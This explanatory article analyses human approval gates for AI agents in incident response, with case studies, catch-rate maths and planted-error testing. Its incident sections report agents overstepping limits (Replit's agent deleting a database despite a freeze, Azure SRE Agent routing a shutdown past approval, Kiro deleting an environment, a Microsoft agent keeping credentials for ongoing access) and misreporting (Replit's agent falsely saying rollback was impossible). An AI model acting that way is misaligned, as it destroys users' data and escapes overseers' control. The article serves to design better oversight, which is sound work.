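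Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals and 20 have the wrong cause. A second model is also wrong about 20 of the incidents, and 12 of those are among the agent's 20, because hard incidents tend to be hard for both. If the two models give the same wrong cause for seven of the 12, their answers differ on the other 13 wrong proposals, and the human reviewer gets a warning about each of them. The reviewer also gets false warnings about eight correct proposals. For the remaining seven wrong proposals, the reviewer sees a confident wrong answer that the second model supports.

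### When models make the same mistake

Models give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

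Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a second model from another company therefore helps somewhat, but it doesn't make the two diagnoses independent. The study used older models and questions with a few fixed answers, so its percentages don't apply directly to root cause analysis.

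The problem also affects models that grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues found that a grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. If a reviewing model misdiagnosed an outage the same way the agent did, it would approve the agent's fix for the same reason.

Taking a vote among more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the majority outvoted a correct model on about one question in seven. A gate should therefore trigger an investigation when even one model disagrees, rather than accept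 the majority answer.

Even a reviewer built on a different kind of model may share the agent's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised decision models as judges applying written scoring guides. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers by looking for contradictions. A model that accepts both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this fails when models share a mistake that is internally consistent, as a wrong diagnosis of an outage can be.

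The second model therefore needs different evidence as well as different training. In the checkout incident, the first agent had searched for errors only on servers running the new release. Another model reading the same errors, even one from a different company, would probably have blamed the release too. The designer can give the second model a few fixed comparisons to run, such as failures by zone and version, so that its evidence doesn't depend on what the first agent checked.

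### Anthropic's case and its advice

Anthropic argues for automatic review partly because Claude Code's users show signs of approval fatigue. It reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. It also describes mistakes by Claude that auto mode's classifier stopped inside the company. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

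The same announcement recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In its earlier engineering article, Anthropic writes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for somebody who approves every action carefully.

The two positions are compatible because they assume different reviewers. A classifier is probably safer than a person who clicks through hundreds of prompts, but it may be less safe than an engineer who knows the service and tests the diagnosis. Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will be that careful. Running the classifier first should help, because it screens for destructive commands and leaves the engineer more time to examine the cause of the problem.

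## How gates have failed in production

In several of the best-known failures involving AI agents, nobody received an approval request, so those cases provide little evidence of how well people review. In others, a person approved a fix that was wrong or that did more than they realised. How to fix the approval process depends on which of these happened, and a company can usually find out from its records.

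| Where the gate broke | What the records contain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The action never reached the gate | A change in production with no matching approval request | Require approval on every route to the same effect |
| The person approved a wrong action | A request, approval and action that all match, and a fault that remains | Give the reviewer a test that could disprove the diagnosis |
| The approval covered more than the person understood | An action with more targets or lasting effects than the request described | Show the exact targets and limit the approval to them |
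| The gate delayed or refused the right action | A long wait, an expired request or a rejection, then the same fix later | Add a backup reviewer, improve the evidence, or stop requiring approval for that action |

One incident can fit several rows. An investigator needs production's change log as well as the approval log, because the approval log doesn't include changes that nobody submitted for approval. The agent's account of what it did may also be wrong.

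### A shutdown that no reviewer saw

In the clearest example, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks. When the logging service failed, the agent should have stopped and called a person, but it relied on a remembered case instead. It sent the command through a path that the approval policy didn't intercept, so no reviewer received an approval request.

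A more careful reviewer couldn't have prevented this failure, because no approval request arrived. Training, a clearer display and more time help only when there is a request to review. If one had arrived, the problem might have been easy to catch, because a request showing only three of five checks completed gives the reviewer a specific reason to refuse, unlike one based on a well-supported but mistaken diagnosis.

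The signs of trouble in the records would be a shutdown without an approval request, and three check results where there should be five.

A program outside the agent would have prevented the shutdown if it had blocked the command until all five checks passed and counted a missing result as a failure. An approval policy that covered the path the command took would also have prevented it. Microsoft's new design is meant to include both. Microsoft doesn't report whether anyone was using the machine or how long it stayed down.

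Microsoft recently closed a gap that let an agent use a different channel to take an action the company had blocked in one tool. It also found that an outside tool could start doing more after Microsoft had connected it, without anyone noticing. Its engineers now check, for each important effect, whether the agent could produce it some other way. This is a better way to review a gate than checking tools one by one, because a new tool can open a new route to an old effect.

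The cloud company Railway had a similar gap. In April 2026, an AI coding agent used a stored credential to delete the production database of PocketOS, a Railway customer. According to Railway, deletions made through its website already had a 48-hour delay, but those made through its API didn't. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, after first indicating that it couldn't. A delay gives people time to notice an action that no approval gate caught.

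### Replit: an approval rule without a gate

Replit is a service where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was using it to build an app. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and repeated the order many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. heise's *Artificial intelligence* adds that a file of standing instructions told the agent to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. No software enforced this approval rule, and Lemkin never saw a request to approve. Replit also used one database for previews, testing and production, so nothing separated the agent's experiments from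 the live data.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty. Many news reports repeated this, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it ran the command. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. He told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent's statements about the damage.

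Lemkin caught a confident wrong answer, but only after the deletion. Vanlightly argues in *Remediation* that an agent that misunderstands a system may be unable to repair it, because the same misunderstanding will spoil the repair. Reviewers should therefore check the documentation or the backups to find out whether an action is reversible, rather than rely on the agent's answer.

heise reports that the app was a demonstration, though it held real data, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. Replit responded by separating the databases. Under the rules in Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database at all. When a user publishes an app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves.

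The approval rule is now a real gate, but users still have to understand what they approve. If someone renames a table and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, they lose the table's data.

### AWS and Kiro: a missing second approval

The dispute over Amazon's Kiro tool began in February 2026 with the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost part of a service for 13 hours.

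Amazon published a rebuttal saying the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions. It said no customers had contacted the company about the interruption. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change.

Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. No public account describes what the engineer saw, or whether anybody approved the deletion specifically. If the engineer read the plan and agreed to it, this was also a wrong approval,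 but if an earlier, broader permission let Kiro proceed, perhaps nobody judged the plan.

Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's don't really conflict. A misconfigured role explains why the agent could delete a working environment, but not why it chose to, and someone designing a gate needs to deal with both. Amazon added mandatory peer review for production access, which addresses the missing second approval. A second engineer would probably have questioned a plan to delete a live environment, because the danger is clear from the wording, but might well have approved a restart that simply wouldn't have helped.

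Neither the Financial Times nor Amazon describes how the team restored the service. The Financial Times also reported a second outage, but Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Too few details of that event are public to say whether a gate failed.

### People who followed wrong advice

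When a reviewer approves a wrong diagnosis, the records look normal because the right person approved the action and the executor ran it, but the fault is still there. Ramón's restart in Google's simulated outage is an example. Real examples from formal approval gates are hard to find, but two large companies have confirmed incidents that involved wrong advice from an AI tool.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a series of outages at Amazon's online shop. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

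Amazon says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have limited the damage from an engineer's mistake. Better limits would have helped, but the bad advice also contributed. A link to the wiki page might have let the engineer notice that the page was old. Checking the advice against the running system would have been safer, because even a recent page can be wrong.

The other incident was at Meta in March 2026. According to The Information, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee then acted on the flawed advice, which exposed company data to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said that "no user data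 was mishandled".

A gate might have stopped the post, but only if the engineer had checked its technical advice. Many gates wouldn't have required approval at all. Azure SRE Agent's review mode, for example, exempts chat messages because they change nothing in production. At Meta the harm came when a person carried out the advice, so the safest place for a check is the change itself, whether an agent or a colleague suggested it. The reviewer should know if the idea came from an agent, since the person submitting the change may not have tested the diagnosis.

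### DataTalks.Club: the same command with a different target

DataTalks.Club runs free courses on data engineering and related subjects. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains how he lost the platform that stored two and a half years of students' work. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a different website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records the resources it manages in a state file.

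Claude had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also just changed laptops and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began rebuilding it.

Grigorev caught this first mistake. He says in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that he expected five or six new resources and saw a hundred. Claude was already creating them because he had turned off its permission prompts, but he stopped it partway through. He then told it to delete only the duplicates and to show him a list first.

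While Claude was deleting duplicate resources, the user copied an archive containing the old Terraform state file to his new laptop. He didn't notice when Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Claude then suggested using Terraform's destroy command because it would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time, which seemed logical to him. The command would have removed that evening's duplicates if the current state file had still been in place, but with the old file it removed the course platform's database, network and servers.

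It is unclear whether he formally approved the command. He wrote that he didn't stop it, and in his interview with Rootly he said that he saw it and didn't stop it, but Rootly's summary says he approved it. Because the prompts were off, Claude may not have needed his approval. Either way, he believed he was agreeing to a cleanup.

The command's wording was the same before and after the swap, so reading it more carefully wouldn't have helped. A dry run immediately before the deletion would have listed the production database. Grigorev had shown he could use such a list during the first mistake that night, when he noticed that the real number was far higher than he expected. A gate that tied his approval to the exact resources would also have blocked the command, because the list of duplicates to delete no longer matched what Terraform was about to delete.

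Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also depended on the swapped state file and a database that one command could remove.

The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Grigorev paid about 10% more for a higher level of AWS support, whose engineers found a copy that he couldn't see in his own account. About 24 hours after the deletion, they restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

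He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself. He has also turned on deletion protection and moved the state file to shared storage. The system tests restoring from a backup every night, and he keeps other backups outside Terraform's control. The backups and deletion protection matter most because they will still work if he misreads a plan. He admits he is probably still overconfident in his Terraform skills.

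An approval can also give an agent access for longer than the person expects. In an early test at Microsoft, an agent's short-lived credential expired, and the agent asked a researcher to complete a login. It then saved the new credentials for reuse, so a single login gave it continuing access that the company's own software was supposed to control. This kind of failure would leave behind a credential that the company's software never issued. Microsoft fixed this by keeping real credentials out of the agent's workspace.

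### Right fixes that came too late

No published incident report appears to describe an outage that lasted longer because a gate delayed an AI agent's correct fix. This must sometimes happen, because reviewers sleep through pages and reject good proposals, and automated checkers block permitted actions.

Delays caused by expired approval requests are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent proposes a correct restart at 02:12, nobody answers, and the request expires at 02:42. An engineer diagnoses the fault independently and restarts the service at 02:50. The postmortem would probably list the original fault and the successful restart, but omit that the agent had proposed the same fix 38 minutes earlier.

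A team can find these cases by comparing expired and rejected requests with the action that ended each incident. An expired request suggests that the gate should have alerted someone else. If a reviewer rejected the right fix and wrote "I couldn't tell which machines this affects," the request needed a better preview. A reason such as "the database was already overloaded" may mean that the refusal was sensible at the time.

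### Why the public record leaves out good reviews

The clearest published case of a person rejecting a wrong AI diagnosis comes from a conference talk by Palcuie, an Anthropic engineer. He corrected Claude six or seven times when it blamed a shortage of servers for a broken cache. An outage report would have had little reason to mention this, because the wrong advice didn't change anything. Claude was answering his questions, not asking to run a command, so this wasn't a refusal at a formal gate.

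Grigorev's decision to stop the first Terraform run was another partial catch, and the public learned of it only because a disaster followed. If he had stopped work after cancelling the run, he would have had only some duplicate resources to report.

Companies describe successful corrections only briefly, if at all. In an article about using Claude as a first responder, Anthropic reports a median of 14 minutes from the start of an incident to Claude's first evidence-based analysis. It acknowledges that Claude "doesn't always get it right the first time" and that engineers can redirect it, but gives no figure for how often they do.

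Near misses were rare in public reports before AI agents arrived. According to ITOps Times, a public database of software incidents called VOID held 1,803 reports from 598 organisations in 2021, and less than 1% of them were about near misses. A company usually has to explain an outage to its customers, but not a near miss. InfoQ notes that near-miss reports can be more insightful than outage reports, because nobody is under pressure to restore a service.

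It is impossible to calculate a catch rate from public incidents alone, because they don't include the wrong proposals that reviewers stopped. Suppose reviewers at one company see 100 wrong proposals and stop 90, while reviewers at another see ten and stop none. Ten wrong actions run at each company. If one in ten of those causes an outage serious enough to make the news, each company has one public failure, although the first has a catch rate of 90% and the second has a catch rate of zero.

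Public reports also overrepresent spectacular damage. Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club all lost databases, which is more newsworthy than a restart that wasted ten minutes. Defences against deletion are worth having, but they wouldn't have stopped Ramón's restart. A designer who learned only from these cases would build strong ones and might neglect wrong diagnoses.

How much is known about each failure depends on who reported it. Lemkin and Grigorev published their own mistakes, so readers know fairly well what each of them saw. The AWS case became public through employees who spoke to a newspaper, and Amazon's reply focused on whether AI was to blame. The public accounts don't include what the engineer saw before Kiro acted, which would be the most useful detail for someone building a gate.

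A company can avoid some of this bias in its own records by writing a short incident report for each justified rejection. The reviewer needs to record only what the agent proposed, what was wrong with it, and which evidence revealed the problem. The evidence is the most valuable part because the company can add it to the next proposal of the same kind.

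## Measuring a gate and working out what it is worth

A company can count the wrong proposals its reviewers rejected as well as those they approved, which readers of public incident reports cannot do. It can then estimate how many bad fixes still pass its gate and whether the gate prevents enough damage to justify the delay.

### How many approved proposals are still wrong

Let p be the share of the agent's proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Of all proposals, reviewers approve a share p(1 − c) that are wrong and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) that are right. The share of approved proposals that are wrong is therefore:

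p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, with p at 10% and f at 3%. Then 100 proposals are wrong and 900 are right, and reviewers approve 873 of the right ones.

| Catch rate | Wrong proposals approved | Right proposals approved | Share of approved proposals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86 | 873 | 9.0% |
| 39% | 61 | 873 | 6.5% |
| 80% | 20 | 873 | 2.2% |

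These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 80% is hypothetical. The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's coding testers and the 39% from programmers looking for silent defects, and neither group was judging production fixes.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, review lowers the share of wrong fixes from 10% to only 9%. A reviewer who refused 3% of proposals at random would leave it at 10%, because the catch rate and the false rejection rate would be equal. Reviewers lower the share only if they refuse wrong proposals more often than right ones, so a catch rate is of little use without the false rejection rate.

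Few studies report both the catch rate and the false rejection rate. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts checking an AI system that rates teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs. If 10% of proposals are wrong (p = 10%), those rates would leave 6.5% of approved proposals wrong, about the same as a gate with a 39% catch rate and 3% false rejections. But out of 1,000 proposals, a gate with the experts' rates would reject 90 of the 900 good fixes instead of 27, which matters a great deal if each rejection prolongs an outage.

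### The break-even test

To put a value on the gate, the company needs three costs. L is the loss from a wrong action that runs, R is the cost of refusing a good one, and W is the cost of review and delay for each proposal. Compared with letting the agent act alone, the gate pays if:

p × c × L > (1 − p) × f × R + W

The left side is the average damage that reviewers prevent per proposal, and the right side is what the company pays for that protection. L should include only the extra harm from running the wrong action, since the original outage continues either way until somebody finds the right fix.

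With the same p and f, and with L at $50,000, R at $5,000 and W at $400, wrongly refused fixes cost an average of $135 per proposal. Adding W brings the right side to $535, so the gate breaks even at a catch rate of 10.7%. At 13.6%, reviewers prevent $680 of damage per proposal, a net gain of $145. At 5%, the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session, they prevent $250, a net loss of $285.

So even rather poor review can pay for itself when mistakes are expensive and fairly common. In this example, each percentage point of catch rate is worth $50 per proposal. If another minute of review costs $100, it has to raise the catch rate by at least two points to break even.

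A reviewer's first checks are likely to catch more errors than later ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts that might contain one wrong financial figure. When the reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts, it caught about a third of the planted errors. With nine lookups it caught all of them, but a production diagnosis rarely has as few as nine things to check.

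A gate can stop being worthwhile when the agent improves. With a catch rate of 39%, the gate gains $1,415 per proposal when p is 10%. If a new model cuts p to 2% and nothing else changes, the gate loses $157 per proposal. The catch rate may also fall as mistakes become rarer. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages*, for example, checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common.

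The calculation should also count only the damage a reviewer prevents beyond what cheaper checks would prevent. In Anthropic's experiment, adding human review after the classifier raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. If production reviewers added as little, they would prevent roughly $30 of damage per proposal at a cost of more than $400. A reviewer who tests the diagnosis could prevent much more.

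### Reversibility and the cost of an outage

The answer depends heavily on whether the company can undo the action. In this table p is 10%, c is 39% and f is 3% throughout, and the dollar amounts are invented.

| Situation | L | R | W | Gain or loss per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example, with a 39% catch rate | $50,000 | $5,000 | $400 | +$1,415 |
| Restarting one of many identical programs | $1,000 | $5,000 | $400 | −$496 |
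| Deleting data that nobody can restore | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $400 | +$38,465 |
| Delay costs ten times as much | $50,000 | $50,000 | $4,000 | −$3,400 |
| Delay and wrong actions both cost ten times as much | $500,000 | $50,000 | $4,000 | +$14,150 |

Reviewing the restart costs more than it could save, even if reviewers caught every mistake. Reviewing the deletion would still be worth $4,465 if they caught only 5% of mistakes. Deletion protection and separate backups also help with the deletion, because they reduce L.

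An expensive outage raises both the cost of waiting and the cost of a wrong fix that keeps users offline longer, so it doesn't necessarily make the gate less worthwhile. If every cost rises tenfold, the gain or loss from the gate also rises tenfold, and its sign stays the same. The gate loses money when delay gets more expensive but wrong actions don't. With R at $50,000 and W at $4,000, L would have to exceed about $137,000 for the gate to save money.

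A company can therefore improve the result without making anyone a better reviewer. Approving the rollback in advance lowers L, and preparing the relevant query before the page goes out lowers W.

### What ordinary records can show

Most approval software already records some of the following, but none of it gives the catch rate.

| Record | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Whether reviewers ever refuse anything | Whether the refused proposals were the wrong ones |
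| Decision time | Approvals too quick to include a check, and part of W | Whether a slow reviewer tested the diagnosis |
| Evidence opened | Reviewers who never looked | Whether those who looked understood it |
| Later reversals | Some of the wrong approvals | Wrong fixes that seemed to work, and good fixes that reviewers refused |

Decision time is more useful if the software records the wait before someone opens the request separately from the time they spend on it. In a twelve-minute decision, the reviewer may have been asleep for eleven minutes and read the request for one. A backup reviewer would help with the wait, but fixing the hurried reading requires a better check.

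Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has published figures that show the limits of an approval rate. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) analysed more than a million production changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Change advisory boards, committees that review proposed changes, approved over 90% of the major changes put to them, and some boards rejected none all year. Of the major changes that went ahead, 3.8% caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

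The FCA reasonably says this raises questions about how effective the boards are, but these figures, like Claude Code's 97% approval rate, don't show the catch rate. Suppose a board approves 900 of 1,000 changes and 34 of the approved changes fail (3.8%). The board caught 75% of the bad changes if all 100 it refused would also have failed, and none if all 100 would have worked.

A board that never refuses anything has a catch rate of zero by this measure, though engineers may prepare more carefully because they know the board will read their plan. An AI agent doesn't necessarily work more carefully just because a person will review its proposal, so an approval gate may not have that benefit.

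The team still needs to know whether the refused proposals were wrong. Once an incident is over and its cause is known, an engineer who hasn't seen the reviewer's decision can judge the proposal. This audit is worth doing because it uses the agent's real mistakes, but it is slow. A team with 20 proposals a month and p at 10% would collect only about 24 wrong ones in a year. The audit would also miss wrong fixes that appeared to work because the outage ended by itself.

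### Planting errors: lessons from airports

A planted error avoids these problems because the company knows in advance that the proposal is wrong. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a version of this for AI decisions about people. Its *Human review* guidance includes "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers make a meaningful contribution.

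Airports have much more experience of such tests. Many insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags, and record whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,199,838 of these tests on 728 officers at one European airport over four years. The officers knew that the airport was monitoring them this way. Fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of bags, and the system told officers immediately whether they had found one.

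Officers who found more of the fictional threats were more likely to find real prohibited items that auditors carried through in their bags. Across 1,184 of these trials, officers found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the fictional ones. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who finds 90% of fictional threats shouldn't be expected to find 90% of real ones. A company that tests its reviewers with planted errors should probably treat the result as optimistic too.

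One reason is that the fake images can look unrealistic, so officers may learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 officers rated 600 of the images, and their ratings implied that 34% of such images contained a visual flaw or an unrealistic scene. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it.

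### Running the test safely

The most realistic wrong proposals are the agent's own. When a company replays solved incidents to measure how often its agent is wrong, it can save the wrong answers, along with the telemetry from those incidents, and use them as planted errors. The telemetry has to contain evidence against the proposal that a reviewer could find, or the test will only measure luck. The set should include wrong causes, wrong fixes and wrong targets, and the catch rate should be measured separately for each.

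It should also include correct proposals from the same incidents. Otherwise the company can't estimate f, and an engineer who recognises a test can pass by refusing everything.

The executor must never be able to run a planted error. Anthropic ensured this in its experiment by changing only the text that testers saw. In a production gate, the approval button for a planted error should send the reviewer's answer to a recording program that has no connection to the executor and can't issue credentials. A hidden "test" label would be riskier, because a program that dropped the label could cause a real outage.

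Blocking the executor isn't enough, because a reviewer who believes the planted diagnosis might apply the fix by hand or tell a colleague to. The system should therefore reveal the test as soon as the reviewer approves or rejects the proposal. It should also make clear that the next proposal could contain a real error. Buser and colleagues note that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional threat.

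Staff should know that tests happen, and roughly how often, but not when. If planted errors always arrive at the same time, the results only show how carefully people review at that time. The company should also promise not to run tests during a live emergency, and cancel any test in progress when a real page arrives, because an engineer who wonders whether an outage is an exercise may hesitate over a fix that users need.

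That promise makes the measurement less realistic, because a reviewer on a quiet afternoon has more time than one handling an outage. A scheduled drill can restore some of the pressure with a time limit, several open dashboards and a colleague asking for updates. It can't fully reproduce being woken at 3am, so anyone reporting the result should state which conditions it covers.

If half the proposals in a drill are wrong, people will probably be more suspicious than usual. But if planted errors are as rare as at the airport, at 2.9% of proposals, a team that sees 20 proposals a month would need about seven years to plant 50 errors. Small teams will have to use drills with more errors than normal and accept that the catch rate they measure may be too high.

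### How much a test result can prove

If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 40%, but the 95% Wilson interval (a standard method for proportions) runs from about 28% to 54%. Catching 80 of 200 would narrow it to between 33% and 47%.

The wider range may still be good enough to decide whether to keep the gate. With the costs in the first example, the gate gains $865 per proposal at a catch rate of 28% and $2,165 at 54%, so it is worth keeping at either rate. More testing would be useful if the break-even rate were inside the range, or if the company wanted to compare two layouts of the approval screen.

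The false rejection rate, f, also needs an interval. If reviewers accept all 50 correct proposals in a test, f could still be as high as about 7%. These intervals assume that the results are independent. Fifty tests on five engineers, using the same three mistakes, provide less information than 50 tests on different people and incidents, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Scores for individual engineers are much less precise. Someone who catches two of five planted errors also scores 40%, but the interval runs from 12% to 77%. At the airport, Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 tests per officer to distinguish stronger officers from weaker ones with a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Where a score has consequences for the person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests. Few on-call engineers will face that many, so a company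 should use the results to judge the gate, not to rank its staff.

The test items also have to be replaced over time. The airport's average score rose over the four years, either because the officers improved or because they came to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest items when the average approaches 90%. Engineers are likely to remember their own team's incidents better than an officer remembers one X-ray image, so a team should retire each planted error after a reviewer has seen it.

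### DORA's research on change approval

Researchers have also studied whether approval helps with software changes that people propose. The best-known work is from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or near software delivery and asked whether significant changes needed formal approval from outside the team, such as from a change advisory board or a senior manager.

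Respondents whose organisations had such a process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA found no evidence that the process was associated with a lower change failure rate, the share of changes that degrade a service and need a repair. Respondents whose organisations had a clear process, in which people knew the steps from submission to acceptance, were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

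The report describes earlier research confusingly. It says heavyweight approvals were "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means fewer failures, but the next paragraph says the research found no such benefit. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by DORA's Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, confirms that there was no benefit. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes its finding that external approvals had "no correlation with change fail rate". The book also calls them worse than no approval process at all.

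That is stronger than the evidence allows. The 2019 survey asked people about their organisations at a single time, and it reached them through mailing lists, social media and their contacts. It didn't assign approval processes to teams, so companies with fragile systems may well have added approvals because their changes kept failing. DORA says that organisations often respond to problems this way. The performance groups also depend partly on how fast teams release software, so a slow approval process counts against a team even if it prevents failures. The result for failure rates doesn't have this second problem, but it could still reflect companies adding approvals in response to failures.

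The FCA reached a more favourable view of oversight, though its evidence was also observational. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer ones. The FCA also found, as DORA did, that smaller and more frequent releases were associated with fewer failures.

The FCA also has figures for emergency changes, the nearest equivalent to an on-call engineer's repair. Firms shortened the usual approval process for these, yet only 1.5% caused a new incident, slightly less than the rate for other changes. This doesn't prove that the skipped steps were useless. The FCA suggests that staff may not have recorded a new incident because one was often already open, or that people took more care in an emergency.

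The main lesson for someone building an approval gate is that the approver should resemble the colleague reviewing code that DORA recommends. An on-call engineer who knows the service fits that description better than a committee that meets on a schedule. DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, also warns against giving every change the same scrutiny, because people then have too little time for the risky ones. It advises teams to measure what share of changes need manual approval and how long they wait for it, broken down by risk.

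### How much review an agent needs

A company choosing between two agents should compare how much human review each would need, as well as how often each is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records. One audit asked whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence, and answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a person.

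The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence level for each system, then tested that level unchanged on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence interval reached the target, here 76% of audits correct after review.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent to a person to qualify at 76% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
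| Lowest human success rate at which it still qualifies | 80.5% | 67.7% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so fewer of its right answers went to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues had no person review anything in this comparison. They assumed that human review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, and the bottom row of the table shows how far that rate could fall. In practice, it could be much lower. Suppose half of the cases sent to a reviewer are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 39% of those and leaves 97% of the right ones alone. Then 68% end up right, which is barely enough for Sonnet 5 and well short of what GPT-5.4 needs.

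The method also lets confident wrong answers skip review. The published figures imply that about 16% of the answers Sonnet 5 would have given without review were wrong, and about 22% of GPT-5.4's. Those error rates might be tolerable for an audit that someone can redo. For a production gate, low confidence is a good reason to ask for a person's approval, but high confidence shouldn't be enough to skip it when the action could do serious damage.

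### When to widen, narrow or remove the gate

The company should do the break-even calculation separately for each kind of action, since one average for restarts and deletions would be useless. It should try both ends of the interval for the catch rate, and then:

- **Keep the gate** if it pays even at the low end. Widen it to any unreviewed action for which the same calculation comes out positive.
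- **Test more** if it pays at the high end but not at the low end, and leave the gate in place meanwhile.
- **Narrow the gate** if it loses money even at the high end and the agent's mistakes are cheap. The action can then run without approval, within automatic limits.
- **Take the action away from the agent** if the gate loses money even at the high end and the agent's mistakes are expensive. An engineer can do the repair by hand until the agent or the review improves.

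The last two are easy to confuse because the gate fails the break-even test in both. Failing the test shows that the reviewers aren't helping, but the agent may still be unsafe without them. In the example with a 5% catch rate, removing the gate would save $285 per proposal, but the agent's mistakes would then cost an average of $5,000 per proposal (10% of $50,000), which is probably far more than an engineer would charge to do the job.

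Removing the gate altogether makes sense only when every action the agent can take meets the conditions for narrowing it. Averages are also the wrong way to judge a loss the company couldn't survive, such as the destruction of its only copy of customer data. Chatrath and colleagues allow for a separate limit on the worst outcomes, and the simplest limit here is to forbid the agent from taking such an action.

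One of their results shows why the low end of the interval matters. A system called GLM-5.2 scored 76.2% against the 76% target while sending only 10.9% of cases to a person. It didn't qualify, because the low end of its interval was 72.5%. A manager who looked only at the headline score would have approved the system with the least human review and the weakest evidence.

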